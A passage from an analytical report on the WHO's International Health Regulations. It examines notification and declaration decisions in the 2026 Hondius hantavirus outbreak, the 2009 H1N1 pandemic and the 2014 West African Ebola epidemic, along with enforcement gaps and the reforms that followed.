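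Doctors there tested him for a wide range of infections, including malaria, and found nothing. According to *Andes Hantavirus Outbreak on a Cruise Ship, 2026* (2026), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, specialists from South Africa, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands met online on 2 May to discuss a possible link with the two deaths. The United Kingdom notified the WHO the same day, when the cause was unknown. At about the same time or later that day, a South African laboratory found hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents.

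The decision instrument gives a clear result for what officials knew before that laboratory finding.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes | Two people had died and a third was critically ill |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Extensive tests had not found a cause |
| Significant risk of international spread? | Yes | Passengers came from many countries and some had already left the ship |
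| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | Ports might refuse the ship, as Cape Verde soon did |

It was less clear which state had to notify. Article 6 covers events within a state's territory, which is hard to apply to a ship crossing an ocean. The WHO names the United Kingdom as the notifying state, but van den Berg, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* that the Netherlands also notified the WHO. Both had a reason to notify, since patients had gone ashore on British islands and the ship sailed under the Dutch flag.

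Three weeks passed between the first death and the notification. By then some 30 passengers had left the ship at Saint Helena. The delay does not show that any state broke the rules, because the 24-hour limit for notification runs from an assessment, and a single untested death at sea might not have looked like an outbreak. The second death and the third severe case revealed a pattern, and the notification came six days after the second death. *WHO to Coordinate Research on ‘Natural History’ of Hantavirus Transmission Outbreaks* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, former heads of government who led an independent review of the response to COVID-19, called for a review of whether a more cautious approach had been possible on board.

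Within two days of the notification, the WHO published its notice. It also contacted 12 countries whose citizens had left the ship at Saint Helena. WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship put the world’s health* (2026) credits the message to governments with leading directly to the discovery of a case in Zurich on 6 May. Van den Berg and colleagues date that patient's diagnosis to 4 May, so the WHO's role is uncertain.

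The virus turned out to be the Andes type, the only hantavirus known to pass between people. On 2 July the WHO reported that the outbreak no longer posed a risk. By then there had been 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled on the ship. Health authorities in 33 countries and territories had followed up contacts, and 317 people at high risk had completed quarantine.

The Director-General did not declare an international emergency, and by 15 May he had not even convened an Emergency Committee. Abdirahman Mahamud, the WHO's director of emergency response operations, said this was because countries had contained the outbreak and laboratories had found no dangerous mutation. Two days later the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in central Africa. The Assembly opened the next day, and allAfrica's account of it describes the WHO handling the two outbreaks at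 the same time.

The threshold for notifying is therefore lower than the threshold for declaring. A state must notify the WHO of an event that *may* be an international emergency, and two yes answers are enough to require this. To declare an emergency, the Director-General must find that the event meets all three conditions. The *Hondius* outbreak arguably met one of them, the potential need for a coordinated response, since dozens of governments did coordinate theirs. But the WHO rated the risk to the world's population as low, and it could issue guidance on quarantine and testing without a declaration. Many notifications should end without a declaration if states report early enough.

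### Restrictions beyond the WHO's advice

Under Article 43, a state that goes further than the WHO's advice must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence of a health risk and any relevant WHO guidance. The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well.

States have extra duties when they introduce measures that significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry or departure to people or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The state must inform the WHO of such a measure and its health rationale within 48 hours of introducing it, unless a WHO recommendation already covers it. The WHO passes the information to other states and may ask the state to reconsider. The state must review any additional measure within three months.

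A state harmed by another's restrictions can ask that state for a consultation on the science behind them. The 2024 amendments let it make the request through the Director-General, who may help arrange the talks. What the governments tell each other is confidential unless they agree otherwise. Confidentiality may make the talks franker, but it also means a government with weak evidence does not have to defend it publicly.

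Article 28 generally forbids a state to stop a ship from calling at a port for public health reasons. Cape Verde's medical teams assessed patients aboard the *Hondius*, but the country did not let the ship dock. According to Think Global Health's *Hantavirus Outbreak Tests Global Health Law Amid WHO Crisis*, the refusal probably fell within an exception that lets ports without the capacity to respond send a ship on to the nearest suitable port. Spain received the ship at Tenerife on 10 May, despite initial opposition from the Canary Islands' regional president. The article describes the president's position as inconsistent with the Regulations.

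The exception is reasonable, because a small health system should not have to accept patients it cannot treat. But a government afraid of losing tourists could also claim that it lacks capacity, and outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the claim was true.

### Disputes and enforcement

The WHO has no power to inspect a country, and it certifies ports only on request. The Regulations contain no fine, trade sanction or other penalty for a state that fails to report, fails to build its capacities, or closes its borders without justification.

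Article 56 offers ways to settle disputes between states, and almost all of them depend on consent. The states must first try negotiation or another peaceful method, such as mediation. If that fails, they may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, who must make every effort to settle it but cannot impose a solution. A state may declare that it accepts compulsory arbitration under rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, but only towards other states that have done the same. A country that loses its export trade to an unjustified ban therefore cannot force the country that imposed it into arbitration unless both have accepted this obligation.

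The 2024 amendments added a States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the Regulations, which includes all States Parties and must meet at least every two years. A subcommittee gives it technical advice. The committee may only facilitate and consult, and it must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. It deals mainly with cooperation and finance, and must agree on its terms of reference by consensus.

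A committee like this could make it easier for governments to admit they need help. It also gives states a regular place to discuss failures, which they previously did mainly at the Assembly and in reviews after emergencies. But it cannot investigate a suspected concealment or rule that a state has broken the Regulations. The strongest tool remains the WHO's ability to tell other governments what it knows, which depends on the WHO finding out about the problem.

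### Evidence on compliance

Much of the information about core capacities comes from scores that states give themselves and report to the WHO every year. A government may score itself generously to avoid embarrassment, or harshly if it hopes for aid. Governments can also invite a joint external evaluation, in which foreign experts and the country's own officials assess its capacities together. This provides an outside check, but it is voluntary, and the host country helps set the scores. Both methods measure what a health system could do, but they cannot predict whether ministers will let a focal point report an outbreak that threatens tourism.

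National law gives another measure. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review in the *Lancet*, searched national legislation for references to an international emergency and to a pandemic, using government websites, joint external evaluations and legal databases, including two that track legal responses to COVID-19. Only 16% of the countries mentioned an international emergency, while 37.5% used the word "pandemic". The abstract says there were 28 countries, but the 48 in the title fits the results better, because 37.5% of 48 is 18, while 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number.

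In most of these countries, then, the Director-General's declaration does not by itself activate any legal powers. This does not prove that governments have broken the Regulations, which do not require national laws to use the term. A health minister may also have ample emergency powers under a law that mentions neither term. But the finding helps explain why so few governments declared national emergencies in the weeks after the international declaration of January 2020. It also suggests that the pandemic emergency may fit more existing laws than the older status does.

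It is harder to measure whether states notify on time. In 2025 WHO staff screened 224,000 pieces of information from official sources and the media and identified 116 major public health events, 70 of which needed an immediate WHO response. These figures show how much the WHO now relies on its own searching, but we can't tell from them how many of the 116 events governments reported before the WHO found them. Measuring delay would also require the date national officials completed their assessment, which outsiders rarely know.

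Compliance during the *Hondius* outbreak was encouraging, but the case was unusually easy. Argentina's focal point shared the passenger and crew lists with other countries, even though Argentina had announced its departure from the WHO and rejected the 2024 amendments. No government had to announce an epidemic among its own population. The United Kingdom had little to lose by reporting an outbreak on a Dutch ship that probably began with an infection in South America. The incentives are very different when the outbreak is at home, as in the dispute over China's reporting in 2020.

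States have complied least with the rules on travel and trade. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal find that governments often close borders against the WHO's advice, and Botswana and South Africa faced travel restrictions after they reported the omicron variant of COVID-19. Think Global Health argues that states came to see some travel restrictions as necessary during the pandemic, and that neither the 2024 amendments nor the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty the Assembly adopted in 2025, addressed this change. It proposes non-binding guidance on when restrictions are discriminatory or disproportionate, because governments have little interest in another round of treaty reform. Such guidance might help a government that wants to act fairly, but it would not compensate a country that lost trade because it reported promptly.

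## H1N1 influenza, 2009: a declaration judged excessive

In April 2009 Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first international emergency under the Regulations. The cause was H1N1, a new influenza virus that had appeared in Mexico and the United States. The pandemic proved much milder than governments had planned for, and within about a year European politicians and a leading medical journal were asking whether the WHO had exaggerated the danger and whether drug companies had influenced the organization. A Review Committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, examined the WHO's conduct. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), is the fullest official account.

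### From La Gloria to Geneva

By early March 2009 Mexico's surveillance system had found small outbreaks of flu-like illness around the country. Officials took them for the end of the usual influenza season, although there was much more illness than the year before. One outbreak was in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people in Veracruz state, which had 444 cases by 6 April. Local media blamed pollution from the farms, and press monitors at the Pan American Health Organization noticed the stories. On 12 April the organization asked Mexico's focal point to verify them. The focal point confirmed the outbreak, applied the decision instrument and reported that it might be an international emergency.

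Two children in southern California had meanwhile fallen ill at the end of March. Both recovered, but in mid-April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that they had caught an influenza virus, apparently from pigs, not previously seen in humans or animals. The United States reported this to the WHO. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States showed that the Mexican patients had the same virus. By then Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths.

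The Emergency Committee met on 25 April and agreed that this was an international emergency. Chan declared one the same day, two days after the laboratory result. Mexico's health ministry had already agreed that the situation might qualify, so she did not have to overrule anyone. At that point she recommended only that all countries look harder for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness and severe pneumonia.

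The system worked much as its designers intended. The WHO picked up an unofficial report, Mexico answered its questions, and the WHO declared an emergency about two weeks after its first inquiry. Other countries soon responded to Mexico's openness by restricting its trade and flights.

### Two alerts at once

The WHO had a separate alert for influenza. Since 1999 it had published pandemic plans that divided the approach of a pandemic into numbered phases, so that governments would know when to prepare and when to act. This scale was not part of the 2005 Regulations. The WHO had been revising it, partly to bring it into line with the Regulations, and posted the new version online on the day Chan declared the emergency.

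The same Emergency Committee advised on both alerts, which moved separately.

| Date | International emergency | Influenza phase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Declared | Stays at 3 |
| 27 April 2009 | Continues | Rises to 4 |
| 29 April 2009 | Continues | Rises to 5 |
| 11 June 2009 | Continues | Rises to 6, a pandemic |
| 10 August 2010 | Ends | Phase 6 ends |

The phases measured how widely the virus had spread, not how ill people became. Phase 5 meant that it was passing between people in two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 meant that it had also become established in a second region. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told journalists on 9 June that a move to phase 6 would not mean that more people were becoming seriously ill. When Chan announced a pandemic two days later, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity.

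This message was difficult to get across, partly because a rising number on an official scale looks like rising danger. Governments had also spent years planning for a pandemic of H5N1, an avian influenza that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, and the WHO's own website had described pandemics in similarly alarming terms.

Health ministries had trouble with the scale too. Some activated their national plans when the global phase rose, although they had no cases. Countries the virus reached early thought the phases came too late, while some it reached later thought they came too soon. At the World Health Assembly in May, several governments pleaded with the WHO not to move to phase 6 without good evidence of sustained spread in more countries. The move had practical consequences, because some governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO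 announced phase 6.

### How many people died

The official count was 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths by 31 August 2010 (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013, *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*). This is far too low, because doctors test only a minority of the people who die of influenza. Many die of a later bacterial infection or of a chronic illness that influenza made worse, and their death certificates may not mention the virus.

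The researchers therefore looked for deaths above the normal level. For 20 countries with about 35% of the world's population, they compared deaths from respiratory disease with laboratory data on when the virus was circulating. They projected the results to the rest of the world using figures such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, a later review, lists the result as 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, roughly seven to eleven times the confirmed count, which covers a longer period.

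The estimate is deliberately cautious in that it leaves out deaths from heart attacks and other causes that influenza can trigger. But it is also fragile, because the first stage had data from only one African country, South Africa, and none from the WHO's South-East Asia or Eastern Mediterranean regions. The WHO also paid for the study and so had an interest in the result, though an earlier study using a different method reached a similar global total.

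The ages of those who died matter as much as the total number of deaths. Most people who die of seasonal influenza are 65 or older, but the WHO's review cites an estimate that 87% of those who died in the pandemic in the United States were under 65. Simonsen and colleagues found that the pandemic hit the Americas hard and largely spared Europe. In France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, their estimates of its effect on respiratory deaths were not clearly different from zero. This may help explain why some of the strongest accusations of exaggeration came from Europe.

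### Borders, pork and vaccine

On 27 April the Emergency Committee advised that it was too late to contain the virus and that closing borders would not work. Chan recommended that countries not close their borders or restrict international travel, and this advice stood until the emergency ended.

Several countries nonetheless banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork did not transmit the virus. One government ordered the slaughter of every pig in the country. The popular name "swine flu" probably encouraged these measures, and in June the WHO and the international agencies for food and animal health agreed on a name that did not mention pigs. Airlines and governments also cancelled flights to Mexico.

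The WHO later surveyed governments about what they had done at their borders, and 56 replied. In the first months, 34 had screened arriving passengers, and half of the 56 had advised their citizens not to visit affected countries. Six had restricted animals or goods, and two had refused entry to people from affected countries. Most of the travel and trade restrictions ended within weeks. The countries that replied may not be typical, so the survey is a poor guide to how common such measures were worldwide.

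Article 43 requires states to tell the WHO when their measures significantly disrupt travel or trade, but the review found that no state imposing such measures had done so unprompted. Only some gave their reasons when the WHO asked. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, argued that the Regulations themselves were at fault. Fineberg's committee preferred more rigorous application of the existing article, and suggested that the WHO tell other governments which states had failed to explain their measures. It also called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the Regulations.

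Antiviral drugs reached poorer countries much faster than vaccine did. The WHO already held a stockpile of oseltamivir, and within about a month it had delivered three million courses to Mexico and 71 low-income countries chosen in advance. There was no vaccine stockpile because nobody could make the vaccine before the virus appeared. Governments that could afford it ordered early, and the first doses arrived about five months later. Early supplies were small because manufacturers grew the virus in chicken eggs, where it grew badly.

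By the time vaccine was plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest. Trials had also shown that most people needed one dose instead of two, and some governments had large quantities left over. The surplus in Europe fed the charge of exaggeration. Elsewhere, the complaint was scarcity, and many people had little or no access to vaccine throughout the pandemic. The WHO sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, after long delays over legal liability, national licensing and the recipients' ability to store and deliver vaccine.

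### The charge of exaggeration

The *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, published a joint investigation in June 2010. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) began with WHO guidance from 2004 that told countries considering antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. The expert who wrote the section on antivirals confirmed that Roche, the maker of oseltamivir, was paying him at the time for lectures and consultancy. The experts who wrote two other sections had also had financial ties to manufacturers. The experts said that the WHO required people who attended its meetings to declare their interests, but the WHO published no declarations with the guidance and refused to release them in 2010.

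The second complaint concerned the Emergency Committee. The WHO kept the names of all members except the chair secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure. Cohen and Carter identified three of the others, one of whom had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline, a vaccine manufacturer, during 2009. The secrecy looked worse because the committee's advice on phase 6 affected vaccine contracts. The WHO did publish summaries of interests for its standing committee on immunization, so its practice was inconsistent.

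The third complaint was that the WHO had loosened its definition of a pandemic so that a mild disease would qualify. Its website had long described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but the WHO removed the phrase in early May 2009, a month before it declared phase 6.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national legislators separate from the European Union, concluded in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) that the WHO had "vastly overestimated" the seriousness of the pandemic, and that the response had wasted large sums of public money and caused unjustified fear. The resolution also criticised European and national health authorities and warned that lost trust could prove disastrous in a more severe pandemic.

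Chan denied the central accusation in a letter quoted in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010): "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." Her denial could not settle the matter while the WHO kept her advisers' names and interests secret. It published both only on 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.

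### The Fineberg review

The WHO's governing bodies had asked for a review in January 2010, before the *British Medical Journal* published its findings. Critics doubted that the review would be independent. Cohen and Carter reported that 13 of the review committee's 29 members were on the WHO's roster of emergency experts and that one was John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee. Mackenzie later resigned from the review and gave evidence to it instead. The review committee held hearings in public and had access to internal WHO documents.

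The review found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions or the advice it received. Its best argument is that the WHO would have hurried to phase 6 if it had wanted to trigger vaccine contracts, but it waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Of the Emergency Committee members who answered the review's questions, some thought the move came too late and none thought it came too early. This is good evidence against a plot to sell vaccine, but it does not rule out a subtler influence, in which experts who work with manufacturers for years come to share their view of how useful a drug is.

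On severity, the committee argued that critics should judge the WHO by what it could have known at the time. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. As late as August 2009, advisers to the US president published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be several times too high. Governments had to order vaccine before anyone knew how bad the pandemic would be. The argument is strong for the spring and summer of 2009 but weaker for the following winter, and the European legislators also complained that the WHO had been slow to revise its position as evidence accumulated.

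On the definition, the committee held that the formal one had always depended on spread alone and that the phrase about deaths came from a descriptive web page. But the WHO had altered the page without notice or explanation and was then reluctant to admit its part in the confusion. The committee also criticised the WHO for:

- keeping the Emergency Committee's names secret for more than a year;
- managing conflicts of interest too slowly, after five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts;
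- consulting only three of the committee's officers before the move to phase 5;
- having no consistent measure of severity;
- ending its routine press conferences after announcing phase 6.

The review committee recommended a simpler scale, perhaps with three phases, and a separate assessment of severity. It also wanted the WHO to name committee members when proposing their appointment. According to the WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the World Health Assembly urged governments to support all 15 of the review committee's recommendations.

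The committee's inquiry followed a supposed overreaction, but its broadest judgement was that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic or any similar emergency. Only 128 of the 194 States Parties had answered a WHO questionnaire on core capacities, and as few as 10% of those said they had fully established them. The committee proposed a reserve force of health workers and an emergency fund of at least $100 million.

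### Blame and later declarations

Chan's declaration of 25 April met the legal test, which does not require a disease to be severe. The virus was new, it crossed borders within days, and it eventually reached more than 214 countries and territories. Most of the anger was about phase 6, the vaccine contracts and the secrecy, but it was directed at the WHO as a whole. An owner that declares an emergency early has to act on poor evidence, and if the event turns out to be mild, the public sees the money spent preparing for something worse. Better procedures could have removed much of the suspicion in 2009, but there would still have been unused vaccine.

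The criticism of the 2009 declaration may have made the WHO slower to declare again. Its next declaration, over polio, came in May 2014, and it was late to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa that August. Chan was still Director-General for both. But this sequence is only weak evidence that the criticism caused the delay, because an outbreak may go undeclared for many reasons.

The review observed that the WHO had set "a rather high threshold" for declaring an emergency. It named three events that it thought could have qualified: Nipah virus in Bangladesh in 2009, polio in central Asia in 2010 and cholera in Haiti in 2010. Its explanation was that declaring an emergency had used up a great deal of staff time and money, and it did not mention fear of criticism. The Nipah outbreak came before the criticism of 2010, so that criticism cannot explain why the WHO made no declaration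 then. It is plausible that H1N1 made the WHO timid, but establishing this would take testimony or internal records from the later decisions.

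## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: a late declaration

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 was the largest on record. It spread mainly through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths before it ended in 2016. Guinea reported the outbreak to the WHO in March 2014, but Margaret Chan, who was still Director-General, did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. Four panels later reviewed the response. According to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a scientific overview, all four concluded that the WHO's slowness was a significant reason for the failure to contain the outbreak.

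### From Guinea's report to the declaration

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. In 2014 there was no licensed vaccine or treatment, so health workers had to isolate patients, trace their contacts and bury the dead safely. Nobody had found the virus in Guinea before, and the country's health services took about three months to identify it. The health ministry then notified WHO, which published the first figures in *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) on 23 March. Most cases were in the forested south-east. But WHO's *Ebola virus disease in Guinea* (2014), issued the same day, also listed three suspected cases in the capital, Conakry, and mentioned reports from the border areas of Liberia and Sierra Leone.

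| Date | Reported cases | Reported deaths | Countries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2014 | 49 | 29 | Guinea |
| 28 March 2014 | 112 | 70 | Guinea |
| 7 April 2014 | 151 | 95 | Guinea |
| 23 April 2014 | 218 | 141 | Guinea |
| Early August 2014 | 1,711 | More than 930 | Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone |
| Whole epidemic | About 28,600 | About 11,300 | Mainly Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone |

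These counts include suspected cases. Infection Control Today's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (2014) notes that laboratories had confirmed 115 of the 218 cases by 23 April. The counts also missed people because some families hid the sick.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which was treating patients in Guinea, warned at the end of March that the epidemic was unprecedented because cases were so widely scattered. In early April a WHO spokesman, Gregory Hartl, told reporters that the outbreak "isn't different from previous outbreaks". Around the beginning of June the outbreak passed the previous record of 425 cases, set in Uganda in 2000. Later that month MSF said that the epidemic was out of control. On 30 July MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, met Chan in Geneva and urged her to declare an emergency.

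Chan convened the Emergency Committee for the first time on 6 August. According to WHO, it met by teleconference over two days, and Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria took part in the opening session. The committee advised that the outbreak was an extraordinary event and a risk to other states, and Chan declared an emergency on 8 August.

The outbreak had arguably met the conditions in Article 1 well before the declaration. By June it was the largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded, and it had spread from Guinea into two other countries. Chan had acted within two days of the laboratory results for H1N1, but 138 days passed between the WHO's first notice of the Ebola outbreak and the declaration.

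About 94% of the reported cases and more than 90% of the deaths came after the declaration on 8 August. An earlier alarm could therefore have made a great difference, but the declaration did not stop the epidemic by itself.

### Why the WHO waited

In March 2015 the Associated Press published an investigation based on internal WHO emails and memos, which CBS News carried in full as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. Two days after the WHO announced the outbreak, a memo to its Africa director reported that health workers were dying and panic was setting in. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in the Africa office, asked WHO headquarters in Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Pierre Formenty, a specialist the WHO sent to Guinea, found patients across Conakry with no link to known cases, so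 part of the epidemic was hidden.

On 4 June a scientist, Lucien Manga, told WHO headquarters in Geneva that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who headed the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, replied that a declaration would not help control the outbreak and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo. They warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

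WHO staff feared angering the affected governments, damaging their economies and disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca that October. They also relied on those governments for information. In June Guinea's health ministry was sharing data only on confirmed cases, and Formenty believed the ministry wanted to reassure foreigners working in the mines. Guinea complained when the WHO published different figures, and the WHO sent Briand to ask for more openness. A spokesman for Guinea's government denied that officials had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

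The WHO rejected the Associated Press's interpretation. In CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*, WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents. The WHO also argued that its work on the ground had been strong from the start and that people confused the declaration with that work. Chan said the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July, when an infected man flew from Liberia to Nigeria.

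The emails show what Chan's advisers told her, but not how she reached her decision. The denial became much harder to believe after the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) reported in July. The panel, which interviewed Chan and had access to confidential WHO files, attributed the delay partly to concerns about challenging governments and about trade, and to the criticism the WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1. This is the best evidence that the 2009 controversy made the WHO more cautious, although the panel did not rank the causes. General timidity cannot be the whole explanation, because Chan declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was spreading.

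The fear of economic harm was reasonable. Briand said that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". Bruce Aylward, who led the WHO's Ebola work, said that governments had restricted travel in response to the alarm when they should have sent people and money. But waiting helps the affected country only if the outbreak stays small. As Ebola spread that summer, mining companies' foreign workers left and neighbouring countries restricted travel, so the delay did not spare Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone the isolation that WHO staff feared.

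### The United Nations takes over the operation

In September 2014 the United Nations Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace and security in Resolution 2177. On 19 September the UN set up its first emergency health mission, the Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), with headquarters in Ghana. The United States sent about 3,000 troops to Liberia, Britain and France promised treatment centres, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers.

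It is hard to say how much of this help the WHO's declaration produced. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* attributes the mobilisation to a growing realisation that the disease could easily spread beyond Africa. The declaration may have contributed to that realisation, but so did the rising death toll and the infected traveller in Nigeria.

The interim panel credited UNMEER with attracting political attention and money but thought it did less well in the affected countries. It took two months to establish itself at the height of the epidemic. It also bypassed the United Nations' usual system for humanitarian crises, in which agencies work in groups called clusters on needs such as food, water and logistics. A regional coordination centre supported by 11 countries closed after about two months because UNMEER replaced it. The panel concluded that the mission might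 have been unnecessary if the WHO had brought in other agencies in the spring or summer, and it advised against creating another such mission.

UNMEER did not take over the WHO's powers and duties under the Regulations. The WHO therefore still owned the risk, since an owner does not have to run the response. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* nonetheless raised the possibility that UNMEER would set a precedent for a new system that sidelined the Regulations.

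To raise an alarm about an outbreak, the WHO needs information, legal authority and the willingness to use it. To respond, the WHO or others need staff, treatment beds, laboratories, transport, money and the trust of the people at risk. In 2014 the WHO had the authority to raise the alarm but delayed using it, and it lacked the capacity to respond.

WHO's outbreak department had shrunk by about 20% in 2013, and the outbreak and emergency team in its African office had fewer than ten people for the whole region. WHO was also dealing with polio, MERS and humanitarian emergencies in Syria, Iraq, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The lack of staff helps explain the poor response on the ground, but it is a weak excuse for the late declaration, because a body that needs help to respond has more reason to raise the alarm early.

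Even a prompt declaration would not have solved the other problems in the response. The interim panel found that the early response neglected local communities, even though unsafe burials were spreading the virus. Public messages stressed that there was no treatment, which gave sick people little reason to come forward. In Guinea, where many people distrusted the authorities, contact tracers were still missing cases in 2015.

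### What the reviews blamed

The WHO's Executive Board requested the interim panel in January 2015. Chan appointed its members, with Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, as chair. The panel nevertheless severely criticised the WHO.

A second panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had no formal tie to the WHO. Its members included Fidler, the historian of the Regulations, and Sophie Delaunay of MSF, which had openly clashed with the WHO over Ebola. The panel's report, *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), appeared that November.

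**The Secretariat.** The interim panel called the delay in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable". Experienced staff had sent warnings, but they either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them. The panel described WHO as used to giving technical advice and reluctant to challenge governments, with leaders who hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy. Ashish Jha, who helped lead the Harvard–London School panel, said in the Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015) that the delay in sounding the alarm was the "most egregious failure".

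The panels disagreed about the remedy. The interim panel wanted to keep the Director-General's power to declare emergencies and add an intermediate level of alert. Moon and colleagues wanted a standing committee, protected from political pressure, to take over that power. Governments have adopted neither proposal.

A standing committee would have removed one of the obstacles in June 2014, because nobody could have seen a routine meeting as a hostile act. But it would still have relied on the same incomplete figures from Guinea.

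Moon and colleagues found that shortages of core capacities in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone allowed Ebola to become a worldwide crisis. The virus spread for about three months before anyone identified it, so no international official could have declared an emergency during that time. Countries outside West Africa had the same problem. By November 2014, more than two years after the first deadline, 64 States Parties had told the WHO that they had the required capacities, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not reported their position.

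The interim panel blamed richer states for failing to build capacities they could afford, and thought poorer states needed help. It asked the WHO and the World Bank for a costed plan. Both panels wanted outside assessments because they did not trust states to score themselves. The interim panel also believed the epidemic might have gone very differently if governments had carried out the recommendations of the 2011 H1N1 review.

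More than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members, introduced travel restrictions that went beyond its advice. Few told the WHO, and some gave no justification when it asked for one. The restrictions damaged the affected countries' economies and made it harder for health workers and supplies to reach them. Article 43 allows stricter measures on good health grounds, so the interim panel went too far in saying that these states had violated the Regulations. The states that did not report or justify their measures are easier to fault.

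The interim panel wanted a study of possible sanctions and a way to take the worst cases to the Security Council. It also suggested insurance that would pay countries for losses after an outbreak. Moon and colleagues proposed that the WHO publicly commend governments that reported quickly and publish lists of those that delayed. They also wanted donors to compensate countries for the economic cost of reporting. Compensation would address governments' reason for staying silent more directly than a list would, but it would need funding.

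### A new programme, an oversight committee and a fund

The interim panel considered whether a new agency or another part of the United Nations should take charge of health emergencies. It decided against both because either would still have depended on the WHO for expertise and to make the Regulations work. A new agency would also have taken one to two years to create. The panel recommended a centre within the WHO to combine the WHO's separate outbreak and humanitarian work. An independent board would oversee the centre, whose head would have full operational authority in an emergency.

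In 2016 the WHO created its Health Emergencies Programme, largely along these lines, and the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, which examines the programme's performance and finances and visits countries where it works. The committee has less power than the board that Moon and colleagues wanted to govern the new centre. It advises the Director-General and cannot order or overturn an emergency declaration. Since 2018 it has reported to the World Health Assembly each year, but through the Director-General, whose programme it examines.

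Complaints about coordination continued after the reorganisation. In *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that the WHO's emergency work is still fragmented.

The Assembly agreed to create the Contingency Fund for Emergencies in May 2015, four years after the H1N1 review had proposed something similar. Its target was $100 million, all from voluntary contributions. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg contributes EUR150k to WHO health emergencies fund* (2026) explains that the Director-General controls the money and can spend it before declaring an emergency. The WHO can therefore send people to an outbreak while it is still only suspected. This corrects one of the main weaknesses of 2014, when staff who were short of money had to argue for both help and a declaration.

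The Assembly that agreed to the fund also refused to raise members' regular dues by 5%, so the fund depends on voluntary contributions from a few donors. WHO lists $353 million in contributions between 2015 and 2025, including $138 million from Germany and a single payment of about $50 million from the United States. Annual contributions peaked at $80 million in 2022 and fell to $10.6 million in 2025, when Germany gave $110,000, down from $10.6 million the year before. The fund paid out nearly $30 million in 2025, according to WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies*, and by mid-2026 WHO was describing the fund's balance as "critically low".

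## COVID-19, 2020: disputed reporting and slow national responses

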